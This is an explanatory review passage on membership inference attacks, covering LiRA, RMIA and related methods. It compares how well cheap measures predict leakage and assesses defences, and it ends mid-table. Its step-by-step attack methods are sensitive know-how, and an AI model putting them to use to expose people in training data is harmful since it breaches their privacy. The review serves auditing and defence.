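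Converting probabilities to logits makes the outputs for a given record approximately Gaussian. Neither the probabilities nor the losses have that shape, because probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and losses cluster near 0. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have losses that differ by only 0.009, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9.

The following calculation uses two invented patients, an eighty-year-old with four diagnoses who did not return to the hospital and a routine case.

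| | Unusual patient | Routine patient |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of models trained without the record | mean −1.0, s.d. 1.0 | mean 4.0, s.d. 0.6 |
| Logits of models trained with the record | mean 2.0, s.d. 0.8 | mean 4.2, s.d. 0.55 |
| Target's probability for the true label | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Target's loss | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Target's logit | 1.73 | 3.89 |
| Height of the "with" curve | 0.472 | 0.620 |
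| Height of the "without" curve | 0.0095 | 0.654 |
| Likelihood ratio | 50 | 0.95 |

The loss attack ranks the routine patient as more likely to be a member because that patient's loss is lower. LiRA ranks the unusual patient higher. The unusual patient's logit of 1.73 is about 50 times as likely if that patient was in the training set as if they were not. The routine patient's logit is about equally likely either way, so it provides almost no evidence about membership.

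If the developer trained the target model on altered copies of each image, the attacker can query it with such copies. LiRA then fits curves to the logits for each copy and multiplies the curves' heights at the target's logits.

The full version of LiRA, called online LiRA, needs some shadow models trained with the record, so an attacker who learns of a new record later has to train more models. The offline variant uses only models trained without the record and calculates how often such models would be less confident than the target model. This figure is 99.7% for the unusual patient, which suggests membership, and 43% for the routine patient.

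### What each component adds

Carlini and colleagues built up both versions one component at a time on CIFAR-10. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + a threshold for each record | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| + logits in place of losses | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| + Gaussian curves | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| + queries on altered copies | 8.4% | 7.1% |

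Without a separate threshold for each record, switching to logits and querying altered copies raised the loss attack's TPR only to 0.1%, so these improvements depend on judging each record separately. Most of the benefit of altered copies came from the first one, the mirror image, which raised the TPR from 5.6% to 7.5%. Using 18 copies raised it to 8.4%, and using 162 did no better.

On CIFAR-100, the full attack found 27.6% of members at the same FPR. Its balanced accuracy was 63.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.6% on CIFAR-100, only four or five points above the loss attack's. By balanced accuracy, LiRA therefore looks like only a modest improvement. The AUC can also hide differences in TPR at low FPRs. When Carlini and colleagues tried different output scores within LiRA, the AUCs were all between 0.68 and 0.72, but the TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

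LiRA finds few members on some simple datasets, where networks overfit much less. In *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations*, Ali, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) tested the offline variant at an FPR of 1% and found 2% of members on MNIST and none on FashionMNIST. They found 6% on both datasets by slightly altering each image to maximise the difference in loss between shadow models trained with it and those trained without it, then querying the target with the altered image.

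### The cost in shadow models

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 and 64 for ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so all 256 took about 26 hours of computing time, but few developers could afford to train a large commercial model even 64 times. Using more than 64 models brought diminishing returns. With fewer than 64, the attack quickly weakened because a standard deviation estimated from a handful of models is unreliable. With so few models, it works better to estimate a separate mean for each record but a single standard deviation from all the records together.

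Ali and colleagues give a much higher number, 2*kN* shadow models for *k* records, with *N* typically in the hundreds. That would be right for an attacker who trained separate models for every record, but an attacker who knows all the records in advance, as a developer auditing a model does, can use the same models for all of them.

The shadow models do not have to match the target exactly. LiRA worked equally well when the shadow models' training data had no overlap with the target's. Against one published network, ResNet-34, replacing shadow models of the same design with smaller or larger networks from the same family reduced the TPR from about 5% to 4%. Larger mismatches, such as a much simpler kind of network, can weaken the attack considerably more.

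Researchers disagree about how much weaker offline LiRA is than the online version. Carlini and colleagues found that its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower with the same number of models. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) ran the same published code, and the offline version did far worse. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.552, compared with 0.720 for the online version, and they note that two earlier papers report similarly weak results. Finding little leakage with offline LiRA is therefore weak evidence that a model leaks little.

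### Using the population to save shadow models

Zarifzadeh and colleagues wanted an attack that works with only a few reference models. Theirs is called RMIA, for robust membership inference attack, and compares the record with other records from the population. It starts from the ratio

*r* = the target's probability for the true label / the average probability that reference models give it.

If the target model gives the unusual patient's true label a probability of 0.85 and the reference models average 0.50, *r* is 1.7. For the routine patient, *r* might be 0.98/0.97, or 1.01. The attacker also calculates *r* for many people who are probably not members. The patient's score is the share of these people for whom the patient's *r* is at least γ times theirs, where γ is 1 or slightly more. The attacker answers "member" if the score is above a threshold.

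Ideally, half of the reference models would have been trained on the record. To avoid training new models for every record, the offline version of RMIA uses only models that were not trained on the record, and raises the average probability they assign to it to allow for the missing half.

The results below are from Zarifzadeh and colleagues. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%, a tenth of the FPR in the previous tables.

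| Attack | Reference models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0 | 0.582; 0.01% | 0.759; 0.01% |
| LiRA, offline | 1 | 0.532; 0.48% | 0.690; 0.54% |
| RMIA, offline | 1 | 0.686; 1.19% | 0.872; 2.06% |
| LiRA, online | 4 | 0.670; 1.38% | 0.878; 3.64% |
| RMIA, offline | 4 | 0.710; 2.91% | 0.898; 7.05% |
| LiRA, online | 254 | 0.720; 3.39% | 0.915; 10.85% |
| RMIA, online | 254 | 0.723; 4.31% | 0.910; 11.35% |

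With one to four models, RMIA is much better than LiRA. With 254, the two are close, and LiRA has the higher AUC on CIFAR-100. Even with a single model, RMIA came within four points of its best AUC on both datasets, although finding members at a very low FPR still took many models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes LiRA with two shadow models as nearly random guessing. This fits the offline version, which had an AUC of 0.544 on CIFAR-10, but the online version reached 0.640.

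RMIA's formula suggests that much of its success comes from *r* itself, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute it to the comparison with the population. A patient's score is the share of people whose *r* is at most the patient's own *r* divided by γ. If the attacker compares everyone with the same people and queries the target once per record, a higher *r* can never produce a lower score, so the ranking is the same as with *r* alone, except that some records are tied. This fits the measured AUC, which was 0.587 with 25 people for comparison (and so only 26 possible scores), 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000. RMIA probably needs few models because *r* requires only an average, while LiRA also has to estimate how widely the outputs vary.

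The comparison helps the attacker choose a threshold. If γ is 1, an attacker who flags only records that beat 99% of the population will wrongly flag about 1% of non-members. The comparison can also change the ranking when the attacker queries several altered copies of an image and decides each comparison by majority vote.

RMIA was also better at rejecting non-members from outside the population. This helps an attacker who tries to extract training data by generating many candidates and testing each one, because most candidates will not resemble real records. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using non-members from CINIC-10, a larger collection that includes ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. Offline LiRA did little better than guessing, even with 127 reference models. RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than that of the per-record test by Ye and colleagues.

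### Predicting the threshold from the record

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack without shadow models. The attacker queries the target with many known non-members, then uses the results to train one model that predicts a confidence threshold for each record from its features. For an FPR of 1%, the target's confidence should exceed this threshold on only 1% of similar non-members. The attacker flags any record on which the target's confidence is above the threshold.

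To make the model predict this level and not an average, training uses the pinball loss. If the desired FPR is α, the predicted level is *q* and the target's actual confidence score is *s*, the pinball loss is

max(α(*q* − *s*), (1 − α)(*s* − *q*)).

With α equal to 0.01, predicting one unit too low is penalized 99 times as heavily as predicting one unit too high. Training therefore raises the model's prediction until only about 1% of non-members are above it. The attacker does not need to know the target's design or how the developer trained it.

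The results depend heavily on the dataset. Bertran and colleagues report precision with equal numbers of members and non-members, which can be converted to a TPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, their attack found about 28% of members of an ImageNet model, while LiRA with eight shadow models found about 8%. On CIFAR-10 their attack found only 0.2%, compared with 1.5% for LiRA. On CIFAR-100 it also did worse than LiRA, even when LiRA used only two shadow models. The CIFAR experiments left 25,000 images for training the attack, which may be too few to learn which images are easy. LiRA doesn't have to learn this, because its shadow models measure directly how easy each image is.

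LiRA might have done better on ImageNet with more than eight models. Bertran and colleagues lacked the resources to train 64, so they copied the 64-model curve from the original LiRA paper, and their attack still did better. However, when Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested the quantile regression attack on their own ImageNet models, it found only 0.06% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. RMIA with one reference model found the same share, and LiRA with four found 0.01%, no more than guessing would.

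Another way to save computation is to make each shadow model more informative. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes recent work that trains shadow models partly on the target's outputs, as in Ye and colleagues' distillation. The reported results on images are better than LiRA's, although training the models still takes the most computation.

### Combining LiRA with population records

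In September 2026, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) combined parts of LiRA and RMIA in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*. They kept LiRA's ratio because it uses information that RMIA's does not. Models trained with a record tend to agree more closely about it than models trained without it, so the "with" curve is usually narrower as well as further to the right. They then changed how the attacker compares the record with the population:

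1. Compute the logarithm of LiRA's ratio for the record and for many population records.
2. For each population record, subtract its value from the record's value, and estimate the probability *p* that two non-members would differ by at least that much.
3. Convert each *p* to tan((0.5 − *p*)π) and average the results.

A *p* of 0.5 contributes 0, a *p* of 0.01 contributes 32, and a *p* of 0.0001 contributes about 3,200, so a few very strong comparisons can make up most of the score. RMIA counts each comparison only as a win or a loss, so every record that beats the whole population gets the same top score. This is a disadvantage when the attacker wants to flag only the records most likely to be members.

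With 254 reference models, half of them trained with the record, the attacks found these shares of members at an FPR of 0.01%:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 3.27% | 11.60% | 4.78% |
| RMIA | 4.35% | 12.66% | 6.83% |
| Pairwise likelihood ratios | 4.45% | 16.81% | 7.12% |

The improvement over RMIA is substantial only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, it is smaller than the variation between target models. The three attacks' AUCs differ by at most about 0.01, and LiRA's is again higher than RMIA's on CIFAR-100 (0.915 against 0.910). In the offline setting, the new attack found the most members at low FPRs on all three datasets, but its AUC was slightly below RMIA's on the other two.

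It is not clear why the new attack beats online LiRA. When it uses one query per record and compares every record with the same population records, its score rises whenever the record's own likelihood ratio rises. If both attacks estimate that ratio in the same way, they should rank records in the same order. Niu and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that comparing LiRA's ratios with the population by win-or-loss voting leaves the TPR unchanged. The gain must therefore come from some difference other than the comparison with the population, perhaps in how the attacks combine the results for altered copies of an image.

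LiRA remains the usual benchmark for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says LiRA is widely considered the best attack when enough shadow models are available, but finds it much less reliable against models whose developers took care to limit overfitting.

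## How well do the accuracy gap and the loss AUC predict what stronger attacks find?

If a model's training accuracy is 15 points higher than its test accuracy, some attack has an advantage of at least 0.15. A developer choosing between two models also needs to know whether a strong attack such as LiRA would find more members when run on the model with the larger gap or the higher loss AUC. Both measures predict the attack's average success fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting how many members it can identify with confidence.

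### Evidence that leakage follows the gap

Li and colleagues ran seven attacks that use only a model's outputs and trained 50 shadow models for the attacks that need them. The table converts their results to the usual definition of advantage, TPR minus FPR. The CIFAR figures are averages over five networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap | Advantage of the accuracy-gap attack | Advantage of the best attack |
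|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.664 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.382 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.312 |
| Shopping records, 100 types of customer | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.290 |
| MNIST | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

The datasets rank in the same order by accuracy gap as by the best attack's advantage. Except on MNIST, the best attack had less than 1.5 times the advantage of the accuracy-gap attack. Li and colleagues concluded that no attack does significantly better than the simple accuracy-gap attack.

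The results do not quite support that conclusion. On every dataset except MNIST, the best attack was a single threshold on the loss, so the table mostly compares the accuracy gap with the loss attack. The study also predates LiRA and measures only average success. The factor of 1.5 applies to averages over networks, but for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.169 and the best advantage 0.324, a factor of 1.9. The per-network figures need some caution, because the best reported advantage for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is 0.57, although the gap of 0.75 should guarantee a higher one.

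Similar attacks can also give very different results on similar data. The attack of Shokri and colleagues had an advantage of about 0.92 on Google's shopping model, which had an accuracy gap of 0.34. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on their own shopping model, which had a gap of 0.19, and got an advantage of only 0.21.

LiRA's average success also appears to follow the gap. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues used LiRA to attack three models, each trained on a different image dataset. All three classified every training image correctly, but their test accuracy was 90% on CIFAR-10, 65% on ImageNet and 60% on CIFAR-100. LiRA's AUC rose with the gap. Three models are a small sample, but the result agrees with earlier studies.

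### Equal gaps, very different exposure

At low false-positive rates, LiRA found a larger share of members on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although the train-test accuracy gap was only 10 points for the CIFAR-10 model and 35 for the ImageNet model. Part of the difference may come from the attack, which used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 and 64 for ImageNet. The ImageNet model had also trained on about 20 times as many photographs.

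Carlini and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different designs, sizes, optimisers and ways of altering the training images. Attacks on models with larger train-test accuracy gaps generally had higher true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but these true-positive rates differed by a factor of 100 between some models with identical gaps.

More accurate models were also more vulnerable to attack, as were larger networks within each family. This is compatible with the general trend for the gap, because a small network can have a small gap when it fits neither its training records nor new ones very well. Replacing it with a larger network could raise accuracy on both, leave the gap unchanged and expose many more people.

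The gap is a poorer guide still when the test records come from a different source than the training records. *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* describes networks trained on digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees and tested on digits rotated by 0 or 90. The training method Random-Match gave a smaller gap than the method IRM, but the loss attack worked better against the Random-Match networks. The study also trained networks on two of three chest X-ray collections and tested them on the third. Ranking the training methods by gap and by attack success gave the same order for two of the test collections, but not for the other. In such tests, an attack may succeed partly by recognising which collection a record came from.

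### What an average can hide

Carlini and colleagues argue that average success is the wrong thing to measure. They compare two imaginary attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time. Attack A recognises 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while attack B is equally accurate for every person. B is practically useless, but A is a serious threat to the people it recognises.

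The AUC does not reveal the threat either. If A identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and ranks the others at random, its AUC is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005.

The paper gives about 51%, but an attack would have to expose 2% of members to reach that. To distinguish 0.5005 from 0.5 by two standard errors, a developer would need about 2.7 million members and as many non-members. The TPR can also fail to reveal this attack if it is measured at too high an FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, attack A finds 0.2% of members, only twice as many as guessing would. At an FPR of 0.001%, it finds about 0.1%, roughly a hundred times as many as guessing would.

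Carlini and colleagues consider an attack successful if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset. They also object that balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missed members and false alarms, although an attacker who wants to extract training data cares mainly about avoiding false alarms. The AUC gives most of its weight to false-positive rates that no practical attacker would accept.

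The main argument for averages is that they are easier to measure, because they use every record. With 10,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows only 10 false alarms, so a few odd records can noticeably change the TPR. Dodd and colleagues computed the area under the loss attack's ROC curve only where the FPR is at most 0.1%, as a developer might to get around this problem, and found that it did not predict LiRA's success. A shared loss threshold finds almost no members at such low FPRs, so there is hardly anything to measure.

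### Predicting LiRA's success from the losses

Dodd and colleagues compared several predictors that need little compute on 37 image classifiers. They trained nine kinds of network on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, and adapted a tenth, already trained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-10. The networks had between 270,000 and 134 million parameters, and all reached more than 90% accuracy on their training images. They ran online LiRA with 64 reference models against each network and recorded the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

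The best predictor was the loss attack's true-negative rate (TNR), the share of non-members that it correctly identifies. To compute it, the developer sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of members have a loss above it, then calculates the share of non-members with a loss above it.

For each predictor, the researchers fitted a straight line to the 37 results. In the table, *R*² is the share of the variation in LiRA's TPR that the line explains, and the errors are in percentage points of TPR.

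| Predictor | *R*² | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack's TNR | 0.944 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| RMIA with two reference models | 0.909 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Loss AUC | 0.802 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.681 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Generalisation gap of the logarithmic loss | 0.562 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Loss AUC, only where the FPR is at most 0.1% | 0 | 15.3 | 12.0 |

Predicting the average TPR for every model would give a root-mean-square error of about 15 points. Using the accuracy gap as the predictor reduces that error by a little under half, using the loss AUC by slightly more than half, and using the TNR by about three quarters. The TNR also predicted the TPR better than RMIA, which requires training two more models. Computing the TNR took a median of three seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 21 hours to train LiRA's reference models.

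The TNR's error rose only to 3.8 points when Dodd and colleagues left out each kind of network in turn and predicted its results from the others, but it rose to 6.4 points when they did the same with each dataset. CIFAR-100 had the highest TPRs, so a line fitted without it had to extend beyond the data to predict them. Ranking models on the same dataset doesn't require this extrapolation. Within each dataset, the rank correlation between the TNR and LiRA's TPR was between 0.92 and 0.95, though each figure is based on only nine or ten networks.

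The TNR cannot give a definitive figure for a model's exposure, because LiRA's success depends on the attacker's resources. Dodd and colleagues extrapolate that LiRA's TPR would be about 0.75 times the TNR with 128 reference models and 0.88 times with 256. The line also depends on the task. When they applied the line for images to models of text and tables, the error was 9.8 points, and the predictions were generally too high.

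### Why the better predictor changes

Suppose 0.1% of members and 20% of non-members have a loss above the threshold. Both groups come from the same population, so about 20% of members would have been above it if the model had not trained on them. If training did not push any member's loss up across the threshold, it must have moved about 19.9% of members from above the threshold to below it. LiRA is good at recognising such records, because their loss is low on the target model but high on models trained without them. In these experiments, it found a roughly constant share of them across networks and datasets, though the theory does not explain why.

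The loss AUC also counts these records, but adds something else. It is approximately

AUC = TNR + (1 − TNR) × *a*,

where *a* is the chance that a non-member below the threshold has a higher loss than a random member. If one model has a TNR of 0.20 and an *a* of 0.50, its AUC is 0.60. Another with a TNR of 0.05 and an *a* of 0.58 has the same AUC, but training moved only a quarter as many of its members out of the high losses. In the second model, most of the AUC comes from small reductions in loss that are too slight for LiRA to recognise at a low FPR.

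In some models, there are almost no high losses for members to move from. Dodd and colleagues explain the difference with Gaussian process regression, a simpler kind of model for which they could write out LiRA's score exactly. Let *y* be a record's true value. Suppose that models trained with the record predict it with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and models trained without it with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The logarithm of LiRA's ratio is

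½ ln(σ₀²/σ₁²) + (*y* − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (*y* − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²).

The first term is large if training on the record makes the models agree about it much more closely. This happens for many images, and the classifiers then have a long tail of high losses on non-members. In small language models, the variances were nearly equal, so the first term was close to zero and training on a record only shifted the average prediction. Dodd and colleagues suggest that this is because similar text elsewhere in the training set already determines most of what the model would learn from any one passage.

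The loss AUC is better than the TNR at detecting such a shift. Suppose both groups' losses follow Gaussian curves of equal width, half a standard deviation apart. Only about 0.5% of non-members, or 50 out of 10,000, have losses above the TNR's threshold, so the TNR estimate depends on very few records. The AUC uses all of them, and estimating the distance between the curves from the AUC gives about a third of the error that the TNR does.

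The results for language models agree with this. For five GPT-2 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the loss AUC predicted LiRA's TPR with an error of 1.8 points. LiRA needed too much compute for eight Pythia models, so the researchers used RMIA with four reference models. The loss AUC explained 86% of the variation in RMIA's TPR, while the TNR explained only 28%. In image classifiers, the loss AUC also became a better predictor than the TNR as Dodd and colleagues used the defence RelaxLoss to make members' and non-members' losses more alike.

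They propose a simple rule for choosing between the loss AUC and the TNR. The developer takes a Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the members' losses, centres it on the non-members' average loss, and measures the largest difference between its cumulative distribution and the non-members' actual one. If the difference is at most 0.5, the developer uses the loss AUC, and otherwise the TNR. The difference was below 0.07 for the GPT-2 models and between 0.35 and 0.89 for the undefended image classifiers, so the rule selects the AUC for the GPT-2 models and at least one of the classifiers. The rule reduces the error modestly. Over 83 models, including some with RelaxLoss, the error was 6.0 points with the best cut-off, 7.4 with the TNR alone and 7.8 with the AUC alone.

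### Estimating the exposure of each record

Even a perfect prediction of LiRA's TPR would not identify the exposed people. For a published table of averages, Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, worked out how exposure depends on the person. For each attribute, take the difference between the person and the population average, in standard deviations. Square these differences, add them up and divide by the number of people in the dataset. If the result is *m*, the best attack with a false-positive rate of α finds that person with probability

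Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + √*m*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula holds for large datasets with many independent attributes.

For an average person, *m* is the number of attributes divided by the number of people, the same kind of ratio that Visscher and Hill used for DNA pools. With a ratio of 6 and an FPR of 5%, the formula gives that person a 79% chance of being found, close to their 80%. The chance falls to 34% for someone half as far from the population average as that person, and rises to 99.9% for someone twice as far.

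Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derived a similar result for linear regression. They considered one fixed record and asked how much higher its squared error would be, on average, if the model had not trained on it. The answer is approximately

2ε²*h* / (*n* − *p*),

where *n* is the number of training records and *p* the number of features. The structural error ε is the difference between the record's true outcome and the prediction of the ideal regression line. The leverage *h* measures how unusual the record's features are. It is their squared distance from the population average, in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations.

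Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay from 20 features of 1,020 patients. The average leverage is 20, so for a patient with that leverage and a structural error of one day, the difference is 0.04 squared days. For a patient with a leverage of 60 and an error of four days, it is 1.92 squared days, 48 times as much. The model's generalisation gap is the average of these differences over all patients, so it doesn't show how unequal they are.

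With 10,020 patients, both figures would be ten times smaller, because a record's expected gap falls in proportion to 1/*n* if the number of features stays the same. This is reassuring for simple models, but the formula requires more records than parameters, so it doesn't apply to the many neural networks that have far more parameters than records.

The last layer of most networks is a linear model that takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore applied the same idea to that layer. Their score combines a record's prediction error with the leverage of those inputs, and it can be computed from the finished model alone. To test the score, they trained 200 shadow models for each task, found the 1% of records that LiRA classified correctly most often, and counted how many were among the 5% of members with the highest scores. Choosing records at random would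 find 5% of them.

| Task and model | Highest training loss | Largest gradient | Last-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 36.8% |
| Blood-cell images, DINOv2 | 74.3% | 82.3% | 90.4% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 74.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% |
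| The same, training only BERT's last layer | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The last-layer score beat the training loss in seven of eight tests, including two not shown here, though sometimes only slightly. It was less successful at finding the records most exposed to RMIA, especially in regression.

Records that are hard to learn may explain the first column. Training on such a record may greatly reduce its loss but still leave it higher than that of most other members, and the loss attack treats a high loss as a sign of non-membership.

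Bai, Hu and colleagues, in *RMR*, propose a measure called relative membership risk for developers who have trained several models on the same records. One candidate serves as the reference, and the score for each record is

1 / (1 + e^(target's loss − reference's loss)).

If the target's loss is 0.3 and the reference's is 0.1, the score is 0.45, and if the losses are equal, it is 0.5. A model's score is the average over its training records, and the reference should be the leakiest candidate. Like a calibrated attack, the measure adjusts for each record's difficulty, but it does not use unseen records. A model that fits every training record more closely therefore always scores as leakier, even if it also predicts new records better.

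Bai and colleagues trained between 33 and 80 models on each of four datasets. They compared the accuracy gap and the loss AUC with the success rate of the best of several attacks, including LiRA with 16 shadow models.

| Dataset | Correlation with the accuracy gap | Correlation with relative membership risk |
|---|---|---|
| Locations visited | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Shopping records | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.72 | 0.86 |
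| STL10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.88 |

The accuracy gap's failure on STL10 is less serious than it looks, because the models were hard to tell apart. The attack's success rate had a standard deviation of only about two percentage points across them. Relative membership risk still ranked them well. But the success rate is the average share of correct answers, so these results do not show whether relative membership risk predicts how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

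### Attacks disagree about who is exposed

All of these tests treat the result of one attack, or the best of several, as the truth about a model or a record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found that attacks with similar overall success often identify different members. They ran seven attacks, each six times with different random choices, and set every run's threshold to give an FPR of 10%. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of members both found divided by the number at least one found. Two runs that each flagged a random fifth of the members would have an overlap of about 0.11.

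Even repeated runs of the same attack had an average overlap below 0.4, except for the loss attack, which involves no randomness and always finds the same members. If two runs find equally many members, an overlap of 0.4 means that 57% of the members found by one run are also found by the other. When Wang and colleagues kept only the members that an attack found in all six runs, most pairs of attacks had an overlap below 0.1. The loss attack had little overlap with any other attack, so the members that contribute most to a high loss AUC may not be the ones LiRA would identify.

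On CIFAR-10, four of the attacks had AUCs between 0.585 and 0.635. Wang and colleagues combined them by flagging every record that at least one attack had flagged in all six runs. The combined AUC was 0.863, and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose from at most 1.0% to 5.0%. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds using the true membership, which a developer can do but a real attacker cannot. Some of the disagreement probably reflects weak attacks, since LiRA had only 20 shadow models here, but adding more made its runs only slightly more consistent.

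### Which measure suits which purpose?

Among the measures that take little compute, the loss attack's TNR is the best supported for comparing image classifiers trained on the same data, if their losses have a long tail of high values. The loss AUC is better if the distributions of members' and non-members' losses have nearly the same shape. The accuracy gap is useful when a developer has published only the training and test accuracies, but a small difference between two models' gaps is poor evidence that one model is safer.

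A large accuracy gap or a loss AUC well above 0.5 is enough to establish that a model leaks, as long as members and non-members come from the same population. A developer who finds either can justify further work on the model without running a stronger attack. If both values are low, a stronger attack is still needed before release, because LiRA may identify some members with confidence. RMIA with a few reference models is a suitable next test that takes relatively little compute.

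Protecting the most exposed person requires testing individual records, preferably with several attacks and repeated runs. The last-layer score can help a developer decide which records to test first, but in the experiments above, testing only the top-scoring 5% would have missed 37% of the most exposed CIFAR-10 images and 63% of those in CIFAR-100. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that deleting the exposed records often exposes others.

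## Can a model be made to score well on these measures and still leak?

A developer who wants a small accuracy gap or a loss AUC near 0.5 can train for it. Many defences against membership inference do this, directly or indirectly, and others change the probabilities the model outputs. Most reduce the leak somewhat, but often by much less than the measures suggest, especially for the most exposed records.

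### Fitting the training records less closely

Early stopping ends training before the model has fully fitted its training records. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss for large parameters, which makes it harder for the model to fit the quirks of individual records. Developers use both to reduce overfitting, whether or not they are concerned about privacy.

Song and Mittal measured the effect of early stopping on a model that sorts shoppers into 100 types. After full training, the model was right on 99.8% of members and 80.9% of non-members, and their best attack was right 67.1% of the time. When they stopped training early, the accuracies were 92.9% and 76.4%, and the attack's success rate fell to 59.2%. The accuracy gap shrank by only 2.4 points, so most of that fall came from a change in the confidence scores, which after early stopping gave the attack little information beyond whether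 each prediction was right.

Li and colleagues designed a defence to close the gap itself. The first part is mix-up, in which a training example might be 70% of one photograph and 30% of another, with a label divided in the same proportions. The second part is a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on training records and its outputs on a separate validation set. If *p*ᵢ are the outputs on *n* training records and *q*ⱼ those on *m* validation records, the penalty is based on

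‖(1/*n*) Σ φ(*p*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ φ(*q*ⱼ)‖,

where φ converts each output into a long list of features. If the average features of the two groups are equal, their outputs have the same distribution. The software compares records that share a label, and gives the penalty as much weight as it can without changing test accuracy by more than about one point.

The table shows the results before and after the defence, using the usual definition of advantage.

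| Dataset | Accuracy gap | Advantage of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, average of five networks | 0.619 → 0.231 | 0.636 → 0.266 |
| CIFAR-10, average of five networks | 0.215 → 0.098 | 0.316 → 0.146 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.280 → 0.139 | 0.382 → 0.220 |
| Shopping records, 100 types of customer | 0.191 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.178 |

Average leakage fell roughly in line with the gap. But the penalty only compares groups of outputs, so a single record's output can still be very different from what it would have been if the model had not trained on that record, which is the kind of difference LiRA tests for.

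Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022), in *RelaxLoss*, proposed holding the average training loss near a chosen target instead of driving it towards zero. The software handles each small batch of records as follows:

1. If the batch's average loss is at or above the target, take an ordinary training step, which lowers it.
2. If the loss is below the target, take a step in the opposite direction, which raises it. The software does this on every second pass through the data.
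3. On the other passes, if the loss is below the target, leave the true label's probability as it is and train the model to divide the rest evenly among the wrong labels.

The third step protects accuracy. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.4, one wrong label 0.5, and the other eight 0.1 in total, so it predicts the wrong label. Spreading the 0.6 evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.067 each, would correct the prediction and leave the loss at 0.92.

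On a CIFAR-10 network, a target of 0.5 lowered the loss AUC from 0.84 to 0.67, and a target of 1.0 lowered it to 0.57. Chen and colleagues also defended seven models using targets that did not reduce accuracy. Attacks that ignored the defence did little or no better than guessing on these models. When the attacker also trained shadow models with RelaxLoss, the best attack's success rate was between 54% and 68% on six of the models and 84% on the seventh. Even these attacks did not use a separate threshold for each record, because Chen and colleagues expected little or no benefit from one.

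### Defences trained against one attack

Adversarial regularisation, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr introduced in 2018, makes an attack part of the training. At each step, a neural network first learns to distinguish the model's outputs on training records from its outputs on validation records. The software then adjusts the model to predict well and also to mislead this network, by minimising

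loss + λ ln(the network's estimate that the record is a member),

averaged over the training records. The number λ sets how much privacy counts relative to accuracy.

MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves the model unchanged and alters the probabilities it reports. The defender trains an attack network and, for each query, looks for the smallest change to the probabilities that makes this network output exactly 0.5. The label with the highest probability has to stay the same, so MemGuard has no effect on the accuracy gap.

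The developers of both defences reported that attacks did little better than guessing. Song and Mittal retested the defences using simple thresholds on the models' outputs. Half of the records in their test were members.

| Defence and dataset | Success rate the developers reported | Accuracy-gap attack | Song and Mittal's best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
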